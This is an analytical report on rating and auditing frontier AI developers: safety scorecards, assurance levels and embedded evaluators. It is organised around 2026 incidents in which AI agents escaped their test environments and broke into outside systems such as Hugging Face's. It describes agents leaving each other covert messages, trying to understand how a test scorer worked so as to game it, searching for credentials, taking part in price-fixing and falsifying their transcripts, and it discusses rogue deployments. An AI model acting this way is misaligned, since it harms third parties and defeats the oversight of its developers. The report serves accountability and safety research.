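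These percentages depend on how the coder divides a document into commitments and on what counts as adequate notice. If a vague mention is enough, only 30% of changes went unannounced. An Anthropic Claude model did the first round of coding, although the sample included Anthropic's own frameworks. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, but no second person coded them independently. Differences in how developers disclose revisions are easier to confirm. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision since version 2.2 of its framework, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Developers also replaced nine files under the same web address or version number, so two people could have different documents that appear to be the same one.

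SaferAI gave its top score to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a new version, which replaced its commitment to pause development unilaterally with one that depends on what competitors do. One reviewer for the AI Safety Index thought this retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in the index's winter edition to B− in the summer one. Reviewers liked the framework's detailed thresholds and its provision for outside review. The grade may fairly summarise the whole document, but the unilateral pause was the commitment that would have required the largest sacrifice from Anthropic, and an outsider relying on the grade would think the framework had become stronger.

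### Objections from companies and critics

Google DeepMind told The Guardian in July 2025 that the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings didn't take account of all its safety work. That is certainly true of SaferAI's ratings, which ignore everything outside a company's safety framework. SaferAI says that it chose practices companies ought to document in public, and that a low score therefore means the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. This standard is reasonable for accountability but less suitable for an insurer, who has to pay for what a company does and can ask for confidential evidence before offering cover.

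Critics can also object that the graders reward companies that agree with their politics. The AI Safety Index gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 call, organised by the Future of Life Institute itself, to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Several of its reviewers campaign for stricter AI policy. Reviewers marked Mistral down because its leaders often play down catastrophic risks. eWeek cautioned in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* that the reviewers' concern about military work isn't evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but accepts that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. Readers who disagree with the panel can ignore the overall score and use the domain scores separately.

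The objection about national habits is more serious. Chinese developers face binding national laws and official standards, whereas scorecards mostly assess the voluntary policies and public reports that are customary in the United States and Europe. To reduce this bias, the Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. The summaries seem to have had some effect, because the institute attributes much of Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's ratings to the Chinese regulatory environment. The institute also stresses that the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe, but a biased scorecard could produce the same result.

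The gap between Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's grades for current harms and their grades for risk assessment could mean that the scorecard penalises companies for not publishing, or that the two companies don't test for catastrophic abilities. Reviewers also had trouble interpreting missing information in the governance domain, where some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. An F in these cases is best read as "no public evidence", and a customer or lender should ask the company for more information before treating it as proof of carelessness.

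In the Transparency Index, American companies score higher on average than the others, mainly because they disclose more about how people use their models. However, the two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, are also American. Among the eight developers that both indexes cover, DeepSeek ranks fourth in the Transparency Index and seventh in the AI Safety Index.

### Untested forecasts without a documented investor

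None of these scorecards includes a test of its grades against later incidents, and no one else appears to have published one. Too few incidents have followed the Summer 2026 grades to show whether the grades predict them. Grades also change slowly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have held the top three places for three editions, so each new edition adds little evidence for a test.

Judging developers by a simple count of incidents could make the best ones look worst. Suppose a careful developer has one break-in per million hours of agent activity and a careless one has three. If the careful developer runs 50 million hours and the careless one runs five million, they will have 50 and 15 break-ins. If the careful developer then reports 80% of its break-ins and the careless one reports 20%, the public will hear about 40 break-ins at the careful developer and three at the careless one.

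There is also no public record of an investor, lender or stock-index provider using one of these scorecards to make a decision. SaferAI says investors could use its work to assess their exposure to AI risks, and Wan and colleagues hope to support investors, but neither names an investor who has used their work. Use by lawmakers and the companies themselves is better documented. According to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 Transparency Index influenced the EU AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. For the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

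Investors may have no way to turn a C+ into a price. Credit rating agencies publish how often borrowers with each grade have defaulted, so a lender can calculate how much extra interest to charge a weaker borrower. Nobody has worked out how many serious incidents a developer with a C+ should expect in a year, or how many fewer with a B.

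## Earlier signs and the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also entered other organisations' systems. These events allow a first rough test of the indicators, because an outsider can compare the public evidence on each developer in early July with what came out over the following months. Nine graded developers and a handful of incidents are too few to settle much, but the comparison shows which areas the graders examined and where the failures occurred.

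### What an outsider could see by early July

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second, Google DeepMind third and Meta fourth. The institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, the domain closest to what went wrong, because the company ran a broad set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. It also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely. This advice was apt because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Readers would have learned more about where the danger lay from the recommendations than from the grades.

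Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in its February rewrite of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. This did not set it apart from other developers, though an outsider could easily have read it as a warning about Anthropic in particular. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such pledges, and four of the other five developers had no full framework. The rewrite also can't explain the earliest of Anthropic's known break-ins, which happened in January, and a promise to stop at a danger threshold would not fix a badly configured test environment.

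Anthropic's system cards contained more specific warnings. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business task, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for user credentials it had no legitimate reason to access. Anthropic later concluded that its models' break-ins were more severe cases of the same two faults: interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and accepting harm to finish a task. An insurer who read those passages in June could have predicted the type of misbehaviour. The severity would still have surprised the insurer, as it did Anthropic, whose audits before release gave no warning of it. The same insurer might also have preferred a rival that published less about its models' faults.

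The best public forecast was about the whole industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and on access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, and let any of them withdraw without announcement. An insurer could therefore have used the report to raise every developer's premium, but not to choose between developers. Even with METR's access, the form the danger took was hard to foresee. One METR investigator wrote in a personal post on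 Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack had surprised her.

Another much-discussed sign, the reorganisation of OpenAI's Preparedness team, came more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so it can only be tested against later incidents. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and the newspaper didn't withdraw its story. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the new arrangement is not in dispute. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The disagreement is over whether a team still exists when its work is divided this way. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*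 (2026), the Financial Times also listed the safety leader Johannes Heidecke among several recent departures.

### What happened, and who found out when

The table lists six incidents. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later posts. Meta's admission is in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

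| Developer | What happened | When | When the developer learned of it | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face and took some private data and code | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible; OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems | 13–19 July | 19 July | OpenAI, in August |
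| Anthropic | Three models broke into three organisations' systems in separate tests | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| Anthropic | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems | January | August | Anthropic, in September |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it | Before 4 August | By 4 August | The institute, on 4 August |
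| Meta | A model hacked real systems during testing before release | Before late August | By late August | Meta, by 26 August |

At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They had also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. In the worst of the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of data from a real company that happened to share its name with the test's fictional target. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

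Anthropic's break-ins began in January, so a prediction about Anthropic made in early July would partly have been about what the company would find in its own records. The Hugging Face attack is a better test of forecasting because it hadn't happened by then.

### Signs that only insiders saw

OpenAI had more than six weeks of warning. On 12 May, agents that it meant to keep apart began leaving each other messages, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviours that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but according to Axios, on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. By 4 July the agents' activity had disabled an internal service. The security team rebuilt it without realising the message board's significance, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents had reached the internet again.

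These were near misses in the strict sense, and like the vent releases at Texas City, they involved the same weakness as the later accident. If OpenAI had been required to report such escapes within 30 days, outsiders could have known about the May escape by late June, but only if staff had recognised it as an escape worth reporting.

OpenAI's investigation also suggested a possible leading indicator, the number of tasks in a test that a developer's models have never solved, which any developer could count before the test starts. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. METR's investigators also found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were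 usually ones with impossible tasks.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports experimental evidence for a related indicator, the share of training environments in which a model can earn rewards by cheating. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with this flaw, then tested it in simulated incidents where another AI system simulated the results of the model's actions. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. In April, Anthropic had found problems of various kinds in more than 10% of the environments it was using for its production models.

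This evidence is stronger than the evidence behind most indicators because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. But the experiment covered only one model, which was trained only on bad examples and tested in simulations by the company that built it. Nobody knows how much the risk rises when the flawed share of training goes from 5% to 10%, the kind of difference an insurer would have to price.

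According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. The falsifications were small, but a developer that counts unauthorised actions from its agents' transcripts needs a second record that the agents can't alter.

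### Why the best-graded developers have the known incidents

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are three of the four best-graded developers. If they were the only three of the nine with such break-ins, and break-ins were unrelated to grades, all three would be in the top four about 5% of the time (4 of 84 possible combinations). Better-graded developers may do more of the work in which break-ins happen, search harder for them or admit them more readily. The grades may also fail to predict safety.

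The pattern concerns only break-ins by AI agents. Lower-graded developers don't have a clean record on other harms, as the reports about xAI's Grok show, and the leaders don't either. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who then killed themselves.

There is good evidence that the number of incidents a developer has depends partly on how much testing it does. The incidents in the table happened during tests, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. A developer that never runs such tests can't have this kind of accident. The five lowest-graded developers all got a D− or an F for risk assessment, which may mean that they run fewer such tests. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs,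 or one in about 47,000. With the same practices, a developer that did only 5,000 runs would have a 90% chance of having no incidents (e^(−5,000/47,000)). If it were careless enough to triple the incident rate, the chance would still be 73%.

The models' greater capability explains the incidents less fully. OpenAI's agents found new security flaws, which a weaker model might not have managed. But Anthropic reports that Claude got in by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. A less capable model with the same open internet connection could probably have done that too.

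The choice of what to count can also reverse a comparison. In the July disclosures, Anthropic's models broke into slightly more organisations than OpenAI's agents are known to have. But only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were involved, about 0.004%. METR estimates that about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched took part in the Hugging Face attack. That is at least 0.7%, more than 160 times Anthropic's share. Neither figure fairly measures relative safety, because OpenAI's agents influenced one another and the two companies ran different tests.

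Better detection accounts for some of the known incidents. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing, so without the review those break-ins might never have come to light. A developer that had never searched would have reported no incidents. The review missed the January case, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

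However, the leaders' detection was better than none, but it still wasn't good. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and its main training runs, and didn't monitor everything else.

Willingness to disclose is harder to judge. It counts in Anthropic's favour that it went public about victims who were unaware of what had happened. But it had to warn them, and any of them could then have talked. It also came forward nine days after OpenAI, when a second admission was less conspicuous. OpenAI's admission is weaker evidence of candour. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already published an account and reported the attack to law enforcement. As with the banks that followed Citibank, the companies disclosed at about the same time events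 that had been more spread out.

The index's risk assessment domain rewards testing, but none of its six indicators covers the precaution that mattered, which was confirming that the test environment was sealed. Running more tests could therefore raise a developer's grade while also increasing its exposure to this type of accident.

Differences in exposure and detection alone make the raw number of incidents useless for ranking developers, so the incidents neither prove that the best-graded companies are the most dangerous nor support the grades. An outside examiner could test the grades by searching an equal number of comparable runs at every developer. A cruder method is to count only the break-ins that victims discovered themselves, since their discovery doesn't depend on the developer's vigilance or candour. The Hugging Face attack is the only clear example in the table, and it happened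 at the second-ranked developer.

### A testing firm in common

All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same partner, which Anthropic named as Irregular for the three it disclosed in July. Each time, the instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. The incidents are therefore closer to four results of a single mistake than to independent failures.

Indicators that describe a developer as a whole were bound to miss this. In April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features. Anthropic gave up far more by doing this than it would have by writing a policy, and an outsider who knew about it would reasonably have lowered their estimate of the risk. But Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third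 parties. Outsiders learned about the transfer only on 31 August, after the incidents.

The shared testing firm is a particular problem for an insurer that covers several developers that use it, because a single configuration error could lead to claims from all of them at once. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, notes that OpenAI later described other incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack, but it leaves open whose models were involved in them. An insurer could ask each developer which firms test its models and who is responsible for disconnecting the tests from the internet.

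Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, state which systems are off limits and monitor the model as it works. An auditor could check whether any testing firm does this by sampling its records. If the firm works for several developers, one visit would cover all of them.

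### What developers did afterwards

A developer's response to an incident might predict how it will handle the next one. The simplest measure is how quickly it discloses an incident after learning of it. Outsiders should also ask how long the developer took to discover the incident, because one that seldom looks for incidents can still promptly disclose those it finds. OpenAI was the fastest to disclose. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, while Anthropic took six days. OpenAI took about nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of the cases it disclosed in July, and about seven months to discover the one in January.

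Early accounts also tend to be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, and took some comfort that its most recent model had stopped once it realised the target was real. By September it had changed its mind. When researchers re-ran that model from points in the middle of the incident, it continued the attack most of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. The correction is a good sign that would not be counted in a scorecard based only on speed.

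OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They read the agents' unedited reasoning and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

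OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and it acknowledged that worries about discouraging future invitations had influenced some of its editorial decisions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies will work. Outsiders need this information to judge whether the same thing could happen again.

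Anthropic's arrangement is slower but broader. METR agreed to investigate all four break-ins over an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information. The six METR employees who received staff-level access to Anthropic's systems in October can also publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The public may still not see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

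Both companies also stopped some of their work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported OpenAI's pause on 18 August. Many training and testing jobs for its forthcoming Astra model stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted the similarity between the two companies' pauses.

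Pausing delays developers' work, and these two companies paused even though both had weakened their written pledges to do so. The wording of their pledges was a poor guide to whether they would pause, but they did so after their models had already broken into other people's systems. OpenAI was also under legal pressure. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it and that other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. The abandoned pledges were to stop before any harm occurred, possibly while a rival carried on, and neither pause tests whether the companies would do that.

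OpenAI's delay of Astra comes a little closer. Axios reported on 26 August that the company was postponing the model's release while it re-evaluated its safety practices. OpenAI has also said that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, so it was delaying a model it didn't blame. But the delay followed an attack by its other models, and outsiders can't tell whether Astra was otherwise ready for release. OpenAI could make such a delay more informative by publishing the original release date and the conditions the model had to meet first.

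## Audits and other ways of checking a developer's claims

If OpenAI published Astra's original release date, anyone could compare it with the actual one. It is much harder to check whether safety was the real reason for the delay, because the evidence is in internal messages and meeting notes. Most statements about a developer's safety are hard to check for the same reason, though some are much harder than others.

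### Four kinds of claim

The table sorts indicators by how an examiner would check them. The claims are invented.

| Kind of indicator | Example of a claim | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Public document | "Our safety framework requires outside testing before every release" | The text of the framework and its earlier versions |
| Countable internal record | "Our agents made 12 unauthorised connections to the internet last quarter" | A written definition of an unauthorised connection, and logs that the agents can't alter |
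| Repeatable test result | "Our monitoring caught 96 of 100 staged acts of sabotage" | The test's code and data, the exact model and monitoring settings, and a rerun by the examiner |
| Judgement | "The risk of a catastrophe from this model is low" | Nothing settles it outright; the best evidence is that independent experts with full access reach the same view |

Anyone can check a claim about a public document in an afternoon, but the document shows only what the company has promised. Internal records are more informative, but checking them requires an examiner with access. The examiner can confirm the number of safety staff from the payroll, but confirming the share of computing power used for safety requires tracing what each machine was doing. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors with limited access to rely on the developer's own account of this.

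The main difficulty with incident logs is checking that they are complete. An examiner can confirm all 12 recorded connections in an afternoon and still miss one that nobody wrote down. Finding it requires searching the raw activity logs, as Anthropic did after its break-ins. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers record every safety incident, including its causes, the people or systems involved and the company's response. They also suggest handing over the code and data behind safety tests along with the scores, so that others can repeat the tests.

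Competent examiners can reach different judgements from the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The review did not give a definite yes or no on the threshold, even though METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and a lot of other internal data.

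A judgement is easier to check when it is broken into smaller claims. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that developers state their safety claims and outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo is now trying this at OpenAI, where it will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will assess. Evaluators can test the claim that "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" by searching records for counterexamples. They can run tough, repeatable tests to see whether these provoke subversion and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Assessing the remaining claim, that training did not reward subversion, will probably still take a good deal of judgement.

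### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, and shareholders get the stronger one, *reasonable assurance*, on a company's annual accounts. The auditor tests the company's controls, inspects documents, asks banks to confirm balances, and then states that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. International standards define this as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

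*Limited assurance* is common for half-year accounts and sustainability reports. The examiner mostly questions managers and looks for inconsistent figures. The examiner then words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the report was materially wrong. International standards allow the work to range from fairly light to almost as thorough as a full audit, so two companies with identical conclusions may have had very different examinations.

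Suppose a developer says that an engineer checks the isolation of every test environment before a run, but 5% of the records show no check. An examiner who reads ten randomly chosen records has a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.95^10). With 60 records, the chance falls to about 5%. In either case, an examiner who found nothing could truthfully report that nothing had come to her attention. Neither sample would reveal whether engineers had signed for checks they hadn't made, as staff at Texas City did with start-up procedures. An examiner would have to test some of the environments herself to find that out.

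### Four levels for AI audits

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues adapted this idea to AI with *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a finding about a developer.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents and interviews | Nearly everything the company says, including how it trained the model | Weeks of testing found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
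| AAL-2, moderate | Several systems, including some of their internal workings; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff from many departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company's tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its own rule for this release |
| AAL-3, high | Every model in full; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
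| AAL-4, very high | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it is trying hard to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues considered the first level the state of the art at the time. They thought the second could be achieved by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in it. The top two weren't yet feasible, but they guessed that, with heavy investment, the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027. They recommended the first level as a minimum for developers of the most capable systems, and the second as a near-term goal for the few leading companies.

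Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second and several million dollars a year for the top two. A company of Anthropic's size can afford any of these. The obstacles are secrecy, a shortage of qualified auditors and, at the top, the need for technology that doesn't exist yet.

For an insurer or a customer, the largest practical gain comes from moving from the first level to the second. A first-level auditor can spot an obvious gap in a policy but cannot tell whether staff follow it. A second-level auditor can catch sloppiness, broken rules and selective reporting of good test results, although a determined fraud would probably still succeed. The level describes only how far to trust the finding, so an audit could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

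Brundage and colleagues worry most about *abstraction errors*, in which readers apply an auditor's correct finding about one part of a company to the whole company. Developers run many models at once, including research versions with fewer restrictions than the public product. An audit of the version of ChatGPT that customers used in June 2026 could have been flawless without covering the research model that broke into Hugging Face a month later. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, for example when a well-behaved model gets tools that let it act for hours without supervision. And a company can protect its product well while leaving the model's weights easy to steal. The proposal is therefore to audit the whole company rather than a single model.

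It also recommends that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do when they can't get evidence. The buyers in Grossman's apple example also assume the worst when a box has no label, but unlike auditors, they can't ask the seller why.

### Government tests and reviews of risk reports

Governments have tested some models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, sometimes before release. In OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, the American testers found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in a few cases also had more access than most outside examiners get, including to internal documents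 and models' reasoning.

Taxpayers fund these institutes, but the institutes still depend on developers for access to models. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern inside the institute. Anyone comparing the institute's results across models would have had no result for this one.

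Non-profits have reviewed developers' reports on their own risks. METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, after reading internal papers, sending the company written questions and interviewing key employees. It reviewed another in March 2026. For a third, in May, METR received a private supplement with Anthropic's internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR (2026) published two versions of that review, one of the original text and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Having both helps readers see what METR's review changed, which the corrected report alone would not show.

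METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was larger. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used free computing credits. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

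An investor who had seen only Anthropic's informal staff polls would have been badly misled. Employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, an outside evaluator, gave these answers very little weight, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

But readers can't retrace METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals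 how to speed up too. That is a reasonable defence, but it leaves the public having to trust METR, so it matters who chooses METR, who pays it and what it is allowed to publish.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Such *embedded evaluators* can follow a model through training instead of receiving it shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

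The two companies have delivered different things so far. The table draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (a Reuters report) and two announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Apollo's terms of access and publication come from OpenAI's and Apollo's own statements, as Mowshowitz quotes them.

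| Examiner | Access | Duration | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | From October 2026 | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic | Enough to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | One review, with more to be considered afterwards | Anthropic must approve |
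| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Four months, with six people | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and many transcripts | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing about internal-only models can appear |

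In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI also named METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the main readers of Goodfire's work will be OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't much of an audit.

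Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report as carried by Boise State Public Radio, adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it and isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

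These limits matter because staff can give the clearest warnings, as they did at Texas City. OpenAI's employees may also have become more reluctant to talk. In October the company dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak.

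The ban on publishing about internal-only models leaves a serious gap, since the most damaging agents at Hugging Face ran on one. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority will read them, but insurers won't have access to them.

However, the evaluators negotiated terms that let readers know when information is missing, which most readers of a system card can't tell. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Readers can then assume the worst about what is withheld, as Milgrom's buyers do.

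Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI deserves credit for choosing credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but that the programme still falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. METR's position at Anthropic resembles the second level described by Brundage and colleagues and in some respects goes beyond it, but METR isn't free to examine whatever it likes, which the third level requires. Transluce's pilot includes some of the access of the second level, but lasts only as long as a first-level audit.

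### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and desk space. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But its first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture would have a reason not to upset a business partner even if Anthropic's fees are a small part of its revenue. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties.

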